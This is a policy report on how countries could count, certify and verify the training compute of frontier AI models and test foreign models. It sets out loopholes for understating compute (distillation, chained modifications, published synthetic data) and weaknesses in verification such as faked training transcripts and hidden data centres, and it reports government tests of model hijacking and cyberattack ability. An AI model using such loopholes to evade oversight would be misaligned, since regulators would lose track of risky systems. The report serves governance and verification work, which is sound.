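*Synthetic data* is text or other material that an AI model produces for use in training. A developer that keeps its synthetic data private must count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples it discarded. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts all 100. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data, because such data may be hard to tell apart from everything else online. Read literally, this exemption would let a developer lower its total by publishing its synthetic data.

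*Reinforcement learning* also involves generating a great deal of text, because the model must write answers before it can learn from their scores. Writing an answer takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6 more. The Commission's guidelines do not mention this writing by name, but the general rule seems to cover it. The guidelines exclude the training of separate models that score the answers. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, of which only 5,000 came after the main training and an extension of the text length it could handle, so the rule hardly affected its total. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

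*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a dispute among researchers over whether compute thresholds should cover only pre-training, the long first stage on a large body of data, or also later training and even the compute a model uses to answer questions. California's law expressly includes fine-tuning (further training for particular purposes) and reinforcement learning.

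In *distillation*, a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger one. The Commission does not require the developer to count the compute used to train the larger model. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a model that it never sells, distil that model into a smaller one, and certify the smaller model at a few per cent of that figure. The certificate would be accurate under the rules, but B would learn little from it about where the model's abilities came from.

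*Failed runs* are mostly excluded from the total as well. Developers need not count experiments that helped only because people learned from them. The guidelines do not cover a run that crashes and resumes from an earlier saved copy. The general rule would probably exclude the lost work, since it contributed nothing to the finished model, but chip records would include it. Those records would also include safety tests and calculations repeated to save memory, neither of which counts, so a certifier that uses the records has to subtract a good deal.

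### One run on both sides of the threshold

The run in A's certificate is above the EU threshold and below the American one, but countries could disagree even if they had the same threshold. Suppose A and B both set theirs at 10^25 FLOP. A counts only training that changes the model's parameters, and B follows the Commission's rules. A developer in A then makes another model, with 100 billion parameters, all used for every token. The figures below are invented and are in units of 10^24 FLOP. The last column shows the total if a country counted all the computation the chips did.

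| Work | Country A | Country B | All chip work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14 trillion tokens | 8.4 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Private synthetic data: a 200-billion-parameter model writes 4 trillion tokens | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Reinforcement learning: the model writes 3 trillion tokens | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning: the model learns from 1 trillion of them | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Safety tests | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
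| An abandoned earlier run | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Total** | **9.0** | **11.2** | **12.9** |

A's auditor would correctly certify 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would have no special duties in A. Under B's counting rules, the same model would be above B's threshold, but B could not work this out from A's total. If the certificate listed the compute for each kind of work separately, B could add up the parts that its own law covers. Itemised certificates would let countries recognise each other's measurements before they agree on counting rules.

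Estimates are also imprecise. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A model certified at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used up to 1.2 × 10^25, and B could not tell which side of the EU threshold it was on. The original certificate avoids this problem because 30 per cent either side of 2 × 10^25 is 1.4 to 2.6 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold and well below the American one. B often only needs to know that a model is clearly on one side of a threshold, and A's auditors could certify that with more confidence than an exact figure.

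### When someone modifies the model

If the original developer continues to train a model, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old. A model can therefore cross the threshold after release, so a certificate of its compute needs a date.

The Commission considers that a company modifying another developer's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. For the model in A's certificate, a third is about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a proportion because the same change takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat the modifiers of large and small models unequally. It admits that few modifications reach a third now.

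If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model used and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant EU threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, half the limit that would apply to a company in B that had seen A's certificate. So companies that build on the model have their own reason to want its training compute certified.

A series of smaller modifications can avoid the one-third rule. If three companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent to the compute used so far, they would more than double the total without any of them reaching a third. The Commission could still intervene, since the rule is only indicative. California's law could treat the same companies differently, because it counts the original training run when a developer modifies an earlier model. On one reading, a company that made a small change to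 someone else's very large model would have to count all the compute behind it.

### Does compute track risk?

The main objection to these thresholds is that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Scholefield and colleagues report the criticism that the link between compute and capability is an observed pattern, not a scientific law. For example, DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as leading commercial models of the time in DeepSeek's own tests, with a third of the compute that the EU treats as a sign of high capability.

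More training compute does not always produce a better model, even within one company. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, although GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI has not published the totals. It seems to have gained more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another very large pre-training run. Epoch expected the drop in training compute to be temporary. Models can also do better when given more time to reason about a question, which does not add to their training compute.

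Defenders reply that the threshold is only an "initial filter", a phrase Scholefield and colleagues take from earlier work on compute thresholds. It doesn't have to rank models correctly, because it only selects them for a closer examination of how dangerous they are. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 were both very probably above 10^25 FLOP, so a regulator using the EU threshold would have looked at both. But a law with a threshold of 10^26 might cover GPT-4.5 and miss the newer GPT-5.

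This reply works better for harmless models above the threshold than for dangerous ones below it. The developer of a harmless model can show that it is harmless, though this takes some paperwork. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, perhaps nobody will examine it. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate such models, but the Commission first has to notice them. American state laws rely more heavily on the threshold.

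The alternatives to compute have problems too. Scholefield and colleagues review proposals to use training data quality, which has no standard measure, or the model's expected capabilities, which are hard to predict. Parameter count is easier to state but harder to monitor than compute, and it doesn't reflect how long the model trained. Compute remains the most practical filter, provided that governments don't treat a low figure as evidence of safety.

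They also have to keep changing the threshold, and there are reasons both to raise and to lower it. As developers use more compute, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer exceptional. France and Germany have pressed the EU to raise its threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, tens of models were expected to pass it within months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but it was still 10^25 when the Act was amended in July 2026.

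Better training methods can produce the same dangerous abilities with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) warn in *How to Catch a GPU* that more people could then break an international agreement, which would make it harder to enforce. Most of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set lower compute thresholds than the EU's, some as low as 10^21 FLOP. One proposal would have governments meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and some researchers would revise it every couple of months.

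A certificate that states only that a model is below country A's threshold could become useless to country B whenever either country changes its law. If A's auditors instead certify the itemised total, B can compare it with whatever threshold applies at the time.

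## How can another country check a claim about training compute?

Country A certifies that the training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Country B can doubt this figure because the developer may have either described the run wrongly or used other computation that it never mentioned. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that draws on interviews with 18 experts, bases its account of verification on this distinction.

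Declared compute is the chips, data centres and training runs that a developer or state has reported to a verifier. B has to check that the declared chips did the work the developer says they did. Undeclared compute is harder to check because B has to look for something nobody has told it about. The developer might have run extra work on chips B knows about, or have chips B doesn't know about.

B does not always need to check both. If it only wants to know whether the model used at least 10^25 FLOP, and so falls under a law like the EU's, confirming the declared run is enough. Developers have little reason to overstate a figure that brings them extra duties. But if B wants to know that the total stayed below 10^26 FLOP, it must also rule out undeclared compute, which would raise the total. Baker and colleagues warn that a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest part, because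 a developer that wanted to cheat would target that part.

### How many chips does a large run need?

Large training runs need a great deal of equipment, which gives outsiders something to look for. Take a run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days on Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so at 40 per cent utilisation it does 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. There are 8.64 × 10^6 seconds in 100 days. One chip therefore does:

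(4 × 10^14) × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.46 × 10^21 FLOP

The developer would need:

10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^21) ≈ 29,000 chips

The run in A's certificate is a fifth of that size and would need about 5,800 chips. A run at the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would need about 2,900. If the chips were twice as fast or the run lasted twice as long, each run would need half as many. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts (MW), so 29,000 would draw about 29 MW. Compute spread over many sites is harder to observe than the same amount in one place.

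### Chip sales records and registries

Another country could start with the sale of the chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes an international directory of who owns each data-centre AI chip. Monitors would count the chips at the factory and follow them through packaging to their first owner. Each chip has its own serial number, and owners would report resales and losses. Inspectors would ask to see randomly chosen chips to check whether the directory was still accurate.

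New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories able to produce efficient AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that three companies make the fast memory AI chips need. They add that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

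Chips that companies have already bought are more of a problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If those were as fast as H100s, they could do more than thirty runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, though they are probably scattered among many owners.

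A registry of chip owners gives away few trade secrets. Baker and colleagues consider who owns chips much less sensitive than how the chips are used, because a rival gains more from a developer's models and methods than from a list of its hardware. They acknowledge that an enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

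B can also learn fairly little from the registry, which only sets an upper limit on what a company could have computed with its registered chips. A company with 5,000 H100s could not have done 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, but B could tell almost nothing from the registry about what a company with 50,000 computed in that time.

### Cloud providers' reports

Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider, which has to know how many chips each customer used, and for how long, to bill them. The chip-based formula for training compute uses the same two numbers. B could compare the provider's figures with the developer's without seeing the model or its training data.

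The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, describes how governments could make such reports routine. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model. The cloud provider would check that notification before giving the developer access to large amounts of compute. Small customers would not have to do anything. The Board considers this technically feasible and compares it to the checks airlines run on passengers and banks run on customers' identities. B would hear of a large run before it started, in time to ask for an observer.

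Bills do not show what the chips computed, or what share of their peak speed they reached. If the developer owns its data centres, there may be no independent company to bill it. The system would also cover only providers in participating countries.

Baker and colleagues suggest that reporting duties can also help decide whom to blame for a violation. A cloud provider or host government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before a foreign inspector does. If it does not report it, other countries have some reason to suspect that it was involved.

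### Site inspection

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a registry and see how the developer has connected them. Some owners would not want foreign inspectors in the building. Shavit suggests that these owners could instead send selected chips to a neutral site for inspection, since the servers that hold the chips are easy to remove and the owners could take out the storage first.

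Nuclear arms control already has rules for visits like these. Representatives of the host country stay with the inspectors throughout, as Baker and colleagues describe. Several of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would add tamper-proof cameras and "challenge inspections", in which a country can demand to see a site it finds suspicious.

Governments could start inspections without new technology if the host agreed. But inspectors would mostly learn what hardware is present that day, not what it did in a training run that has already finished. A visit can also reveal the size and layout of a cluster, which some developers prefer to keep private.

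### Satellites and electricity

B can look for large data centres without anyone's permission by using satellite images of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has large water-cooled equipment that would be unusual for another building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container.

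Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a computer program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. On this evidence, B would probably notice a site with the 29,000 chips for the larger run, but it could easily miss one with the 5,800 chips that A's developer needed.

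Those results are for sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other countries cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The 29,000 chips in the example are within this range.

Electricity records have similar limits. Unlike most offices, data centres draw power steadily day and night, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. There could be many thousands of smaller ones. B would also need A's electricity companies to share their records.

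The electricity bill for a declared site can help B check the developer's arithmetic. At the rate given above, 5,800 H100s would use about 14 gigawatt-hours in 100 days. If the site used five times as much and the developer reported no other work there, B would want an explanation.

Sensors inside the data centre could provide more detail. In a method Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, sensors record the power that the chips draw, and a verifier estimates how much the declared work should have needed. Undeclared work might appear as unexplained power use, declared work that seems to run too slowly, or a pattern of power use that does not fit the declared task. Sensors reveal much less than access to the model would, but developers may worry that the devices contain spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides inspect the designs and physically scan the devices.

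Researchers have begun to test the idea on single chips. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew while it trained models, answered queries and did work unrelated to AI. Some of the recordings include short periods of training within work declared as answering queries. A method that works on one chip would still need to be tested on a cluster, where thousands of chips work together and share cooling. Baker and colleagues list designing suitable sensors and predicting normal power use among the unsolved problems.

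### Re-running part of the training

Checking the training itself gives B much better evidence about the declared run. During a long run, developers regularly save checkpoints, or copies of the model's parameters, so that they can resume after a crash. Shavit proposed using these checkpoints as evidence, adapting a 2021 method called proof-of-learning that was meant to help developers prove they had trained a particular model.

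The check works roughly as follows:

1. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with its settings, the training data in the order used, and a series of checkpoints.
2. It gives the verifier a *hash* of each part. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Anyone who changes the file gets a different code, but the code does not reveal what the file contains.
3. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random.
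4. The developer brings the files for those segments to a computer that both sides trust. The computer confirms that the files match the hashes, starts from the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training steps up to the later one.
5. The computer compares the result with the checkpoint that the developer saved.

If W is the saved checkpoint and W′ is the repeated one, the segment passes when the distance between them is small:

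‖W′ − W‖ < ε

The tolerance ε has to be large enough to cover the small differences in how chips round numbers from one run to the next, or honest developers will fail the check. If it is too large, cheating becomes easier.

If the check passes, B has evidence that training with the declared data and settings leads from one checkpoint to the next. The trusted computer can also read the model's size and the number of tokens from the transcript, so B can calculate total compute without relying on the developer for those figures. The check doesn't cover training runs for which B has no transcript.

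The verifier only needs to repeat a small part of the run. Re-running 0.1 per cent of the run in A's certificate would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in about six days at 40 per cent utilisation. The developer also has to pay for storage, because each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. Shavit thinks developers would accept an extra cost of 1 per cent of their training budget much more readily than 20 per cent.

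To protect trade secrets, the trusted computer has no connection to the outside world. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies the chips and guards them against tampering, while the developer controls what information leaves the room. The verifier might learn only whether each segment passed.

Nobody has yet shown that the check is secure against a determined developer. Shavit noted that researchers had already found ways to fool the original method. A good check would take few resources to run, while producing a false transcript that passed it would take a great many. An AI developer is a harder opponent than the impostor that proof-of-learning was designed to catch, because it has the true transcript to work from and might be willing to put more resources into a false one than it put into the original run. Shavit left finding a provably secure method to later research, and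 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting false transcripts as an open problem in 2025.

The verifier has some advantages. The developer has to hand over its hashes before it knows what the verifier will test, and the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. Shavit also proposes starting every run from random parameters produced by an agreed method, which would prevent a developer from reporting one long run as several short ones.

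*SciCheck* (2026) shows how a verifier could choose the segments fairly while limiting how much data the developer must store. At the end of each pass through the training data, the developer publishes one hash that covers all the checkpoints from that pass. The choice of segments then depends on a random number generated after the developer publishes the hash. After the draw, the developer can delete the checkpoints that were not selected.

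Rounding differences remain a practical difficulty. According to *OVIG* (2026), exact repetition is hard to achieve in training software optimised for speed. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) deals with this by requiring the repeated calculation to match only within a tolerance. The hashes must still match exactly, which shows that nobody has altered the records.

If the developer could prove mathematically that it did the calculation correctly, another country would not need to repeat any of it. Cryptographers can construct such proofs without revealing the underlying data, but *OVIG* describes them as still too resource-intensive for routine training of large models.

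### How many random checks are enough?

Most of these methods let the verifier examine a sample instead of everything. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 5 per cent of the records are false and B checks 60. Each check has a 95 per cent chance of drawing a true record, so the chance that all 60 are true is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. B therefore has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

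| Share of records that are false | Random checks | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 95.4% |
| 1% | 300 | 95.1% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95.0% |

The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. Sixty checks are almost as likely to find a false record among a million records as among ten thousand, if the same share is false. This helps a country with few inspectors. But when the false share is a tenth as large, B needs ten times as many checks to have the same chance of finding a false record.

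The calculation also assumes that B recognises every false record it checks. If B recognises a false record only half the time, the chance of success with 60 checks falls from 95 per cent to 78 per cent.

Most importantly, the inventory has to be complete. Suppose a developer owns 25,000 chips but lists only 20,000. B could inspect 60 of the listed chips, or all 20,000, and find nothing wrong, because the sample is drawn only from the list. Random checks can test a declaration very efficiently, but B needs sales records, satellite images or informants to find unlisted chips.

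### Recording network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on a data centre's cables that hashes all traffic in and out and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The developer stores the original data. Later, the verifier picks some hashes, and the developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work to check whether it gives the same output.

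Each side worries that the other might tamper with the device. Cankaya and colleagues therefore send copies of the signals to both sides through optical splitters, simple glass components that divide a beam of light. The developer can check that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can check whether the developer has altered them, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied.

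Very short messages would need extra protection, because a verifier could discover their contents by hashing every likely message and looking for a match. The design would therefore hash larger blocks of traffic, which have far too many possible contents to guess.

The cost estimate is for a data centre with 100,000 chips that produces 200 million tokens a second for customers. In the least efficient arrangement it covers, the developer would store about 1,260 petabytes of data a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. The developer's hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre. Better data management could reduce storage by several orders of magnitude. The device would delay traffic by a fraction of a second.

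These are calculations, since nobody has built the device. Cankaya and colleagues tested a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits a second, while the data centre in their estimate would send out about 320,000 megabits a second. They argue that existing network equipment does similar work at high speed, and that a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

The design suits a data centre that answers customers' questions better than one that trains models. A training run can go on for weeks without sending much data out of the building, and most of its traffic passes between chips inside. A verifier would need recorders on the internal network to observe that traffic. Baker and colleagues think that these could be added to existing chips and could reveal large undeclared jobs, but the strongest versions would require new hardware around the chips. No one yet has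 a reliable way to tell from a sample of internal traffic that a cluster did only the work its owner declared.

### Functions built into chips

The chips could also keep their own records. Many already have *secure boot*, which is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software. If that software kept a log and the chip signed it with a secret key, a verifier could in principle confirm which code and data produced a model. A related feature, *confidential computing*, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows to the other. Britain's AI safety institute has used it to pilot confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology.

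Shavit's proposal combines chip logs with inspections. At random moments, software built into the chip would pause the chip's work and record a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory. An inspector who later examined the chip would ask the developer for a training transcript that accounted for the hash. If the developer had none, the chip might have taken part in an undeclared run. This would help B find undeclared work on known chips, which B cannot find by checking declared transcripts.

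Inspectors would need to check only a sample of the chips. Shavit assumed that each chip recorded a hash about once every ten days. For a company with 100,000 H100s, he calculated that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimated 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The world now has about twice as many chips as he assumed, so the same method might need twice as many inspectors.

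The scheme's guarantee applies only to runs at least twice as large as its limit. A hash from the first half of such a run would look the same as one from a run that stopped before exceeding the limit. Governments that wanted to catch every run above 10^25 FLOP would therefore have to set the limit at half that amount.

These checks work only if the chips are secure, and their record is poor. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own versions of these features and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Shavit writes that the built-in software also cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other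 heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert estimates for developing chips better suited to verification range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It expects that sophisticated verification features would take a few years to develop and build into enough of the world's chips. These features could give a verifier the fullest view of a chip's work without revealing the model.

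Some proposals would go further and prevent chips from running work that a verifier had not approved. This would enforce a rule as well as check compliance with it, but whoever controlled the approvals could misuse them, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to consent.

### Whistleblowers

Training a frontier model takes many people, and one of them may report a false declaration. Baker and colleagues propose programmes that would let staff report violations to a verifier in confidence. The scope of these reports would be narrow, to protect unrelated trade secrets. Verifiers could also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. Neither method requires new technology, so governments could introduce them sooner than most other methods.

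Staff can also help B answer both questions. An engineer might know that a run lasted two months longer than the developer reported, or that the developer rents a data centre missing from its list. But few employees would know the total compute, so B would normally treat an employee's report as a reason to investigate rather than as proof of a different figure.

How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A government that helped conceal a training run could choose staff it trusted and punish anyone who spoke out. A lack of whistleblower reports gives B some reassurance if staff in the other country can safely report their employers, but very little if they can't.

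### Allies can manage now, but rivals cannot

| Method | Between allies | Between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and registries | Enough to show what chips a developer has | Useful for new chips, with too many gaps for old ones |
| Cloud providers' reports | Good evidence of chip-hours | Need an independent check |
| Site inspection | Occasional visits | Frequent access, which the host may refuse |
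| Satellites and electricity | A check on declared sites | Needed to look for hidden sites, but may miss them |
| Re-running part of the training | Worth adding when the total is close to a threshold | Not yet secure enough |
| Recording network traffic | Unnecessary for most certificates | Promising, but nobody has built it |
| Functions built into chips | Existing features may be good enough | Not secure enough |
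| Whistleblowers | Useful if the law protects them | Unreliable where the state can punish them |

If A and B are allies, ordinary records should be enough for most certificates. The cloud provider or chip logs would supply the chip-hours, the electricity company would supply the power use, and the developer would supply the model's size and the amount of training data. A's auditors could then calculate the total compute in two ways and visit the site. To falsify the total, the developer would have to make several sets of records agree, including some held by other companies. As with safety practices, B would rely on A's government to punish false declarations. For compute, B would also rely on that government to know about large data centres on its territory.

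A rival could not rely on A's government in this way. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes verification for rivals that would be far more intrusive than anything in a normal trade agreement. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Governments would find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners used them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

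Scher and colleagues believe that these measures would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on hidden sites suggest more caution. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, but a run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than nine months. A search that could find the largest runs might therefore miss runs at the treaty's much lower limit.

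Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for AI treaties and found that the proposals gave more attention to monitoring known chips than to finding hidden ones. If inspectors could not tell what known chips were doing, the countries could switch the chips off as a last resort. Switching them off might save a treaty that limits future training, but it would not help B check a certificate for a run that had already finished.

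Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification, so that they could still check claims if one layer failed. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the layers based on chips and sensors, while whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could offer some assurance with little preparation. That assurance is not enough for a rival that needs to know that total training compute stayed below a limit. The rival could still treat the compute figure on A's certificate as a minimum, and apply its own rules to any model whose developer admits to crossing the threshold.

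## What can be recognised when a foreign developer discloses little?

Suppose a developer in country A starts selling a new model in country B and publishes only a few test scores. B can test the model if it can get a copy, but much of what A certifies happens inside the company. Whether B can learn about that depends largely on why the developer, or its government, has disclosed so little.

### Why the information is missing

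*Trade secrets* are the most familiar reason for disclosing little. Developers fear that rivals will copy their methods, and Anthropic withholds its models' architecture even from the METR staff who work in its offices. B may be able to solve this problem by promising confidentiality, since developers mostly want to keep their records from competitors.

Such a promise helps less with *state secrecy*. According to the think tank CEPA, the United States has run a classified process for testing AI models since June 2026, and other governments don't want to depend on its results. A government can also leave others uninformed through indecision. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that the American institute CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

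A developer may have *no legal presence* in B. If it has no office, staff or assets there, B can send it questions but cannot easily punish it for ignoring them.

Sometimes A's own regulators know little because A has *weak reporting duties*, and a recognition agreement cannot supply information that A never collected. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information. They found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

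Finally, a developer may release a model's *weights*, or parameters, without explaining how it made them. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* finds that developers who release weights tend to disclose more than others, but that DeepSeek and Meta, two of the largest, are "quite opaque".

Every developer is foreign to most governments, and American companies can be as hard to examine as Chinese ones. By May 2026 the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos without getting access to the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A month later the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2, which the Commission could download without requesting access.

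### How much do developers disclose?

Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere score developers each year on how much they publish about their models and practices. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers had made several questions harder and added new companies, so the fall does not necessarily mean the same companies became more secretive.

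In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three years. Developers closer to the frontier scored much lower: Anthropic 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26, the French company Mistral 18 and xAI 14. American companies scored both above and below the two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A company's total score on the index matters less to country B than its answers on compute and risk. Training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about. DeepSeek's V3 report was unusual in letting outsiders calculate training compute in two ways. Companies tend to publish the results of their risk evaluations but say much less about how they did them. The index also measures whether a company has published something, not whether it is true, so even a high score would not be conclusive.

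Published safety frameworks are more unevenly spread. In 2025 METR listed twelve companies that had one, nine of them American and the others Canadian, South Korean and Emirati. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a framework, but it was not on the list. B cannot ask whether a developer followed its own framework if the developer has none.

### What governments learned by downloading the weights

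Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so CAISI could test it without Z.ai's help. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI copied the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published results, and got matching scores. This gave CAISI some assurance that it had set the model up correctly before it ran its own tests.

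CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI had written and that the model could not have seen in training. Z.ai had claimed that the model's coding ability was between that of the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Z.ai had published no results on cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's work on these subjects provided new information. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but none of ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on a web browser step by step. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did. However, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent with email, calendars and documents.

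An earlier evaluation shows how accurate scores can mislead. DeepSeek's own figures for its V4 Pro model put it level with American models about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, so it had no reason to think the company had invented them. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's report left out several on which the model did badly, including two with unpublished questions. CAISI had committed to its list of tests before seeing any results. If A's auditors certified only the scores a developer chose to report, B could overestimate the model even if every score was correct.

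Britain's AI safety institute, known as AISI, tested the same two Chinese models in July 2026, looking only at their ability to carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used two kinds of test:

- *Narrow tasks*, 70 of them, ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to problems for an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.
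- *Cyber ranges* are simulated networks that the model has to attack from start to finish. The main one has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. On the main range, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. AISI concluded that the best models with public weights were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than tasks. It probably underestimated both models slightly, since it made no special effort to bring out their best performance.

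Many governments can afford these tests. At advertised prices, one attempt at the range costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The main expense is paying the people who design the tests and judge the results.

CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, although AISI found it weaker on long attacks. Because the two institutes largely agreed after using different tests on the same public files, a third country has good reason to accept such results without repeating the work.

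UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model's release and before its weights were due. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. But the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. They scored GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on that benchmark, while CAISI alone had reported 21.4 per cent two weeks earlier, which is another reason to ask for test settings as well as scores.

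### What a download cannot show

| What B wants to know | If the weights are public | If B can use only the online service |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | B can test it on its own computers | B sees only what the safeguards let through |
| Whether safeguards prevent misuse | B can test them, but users can remove them | B can test them, but the developer can change them |
| How many parameters it has | B can count them | B can only estimate |
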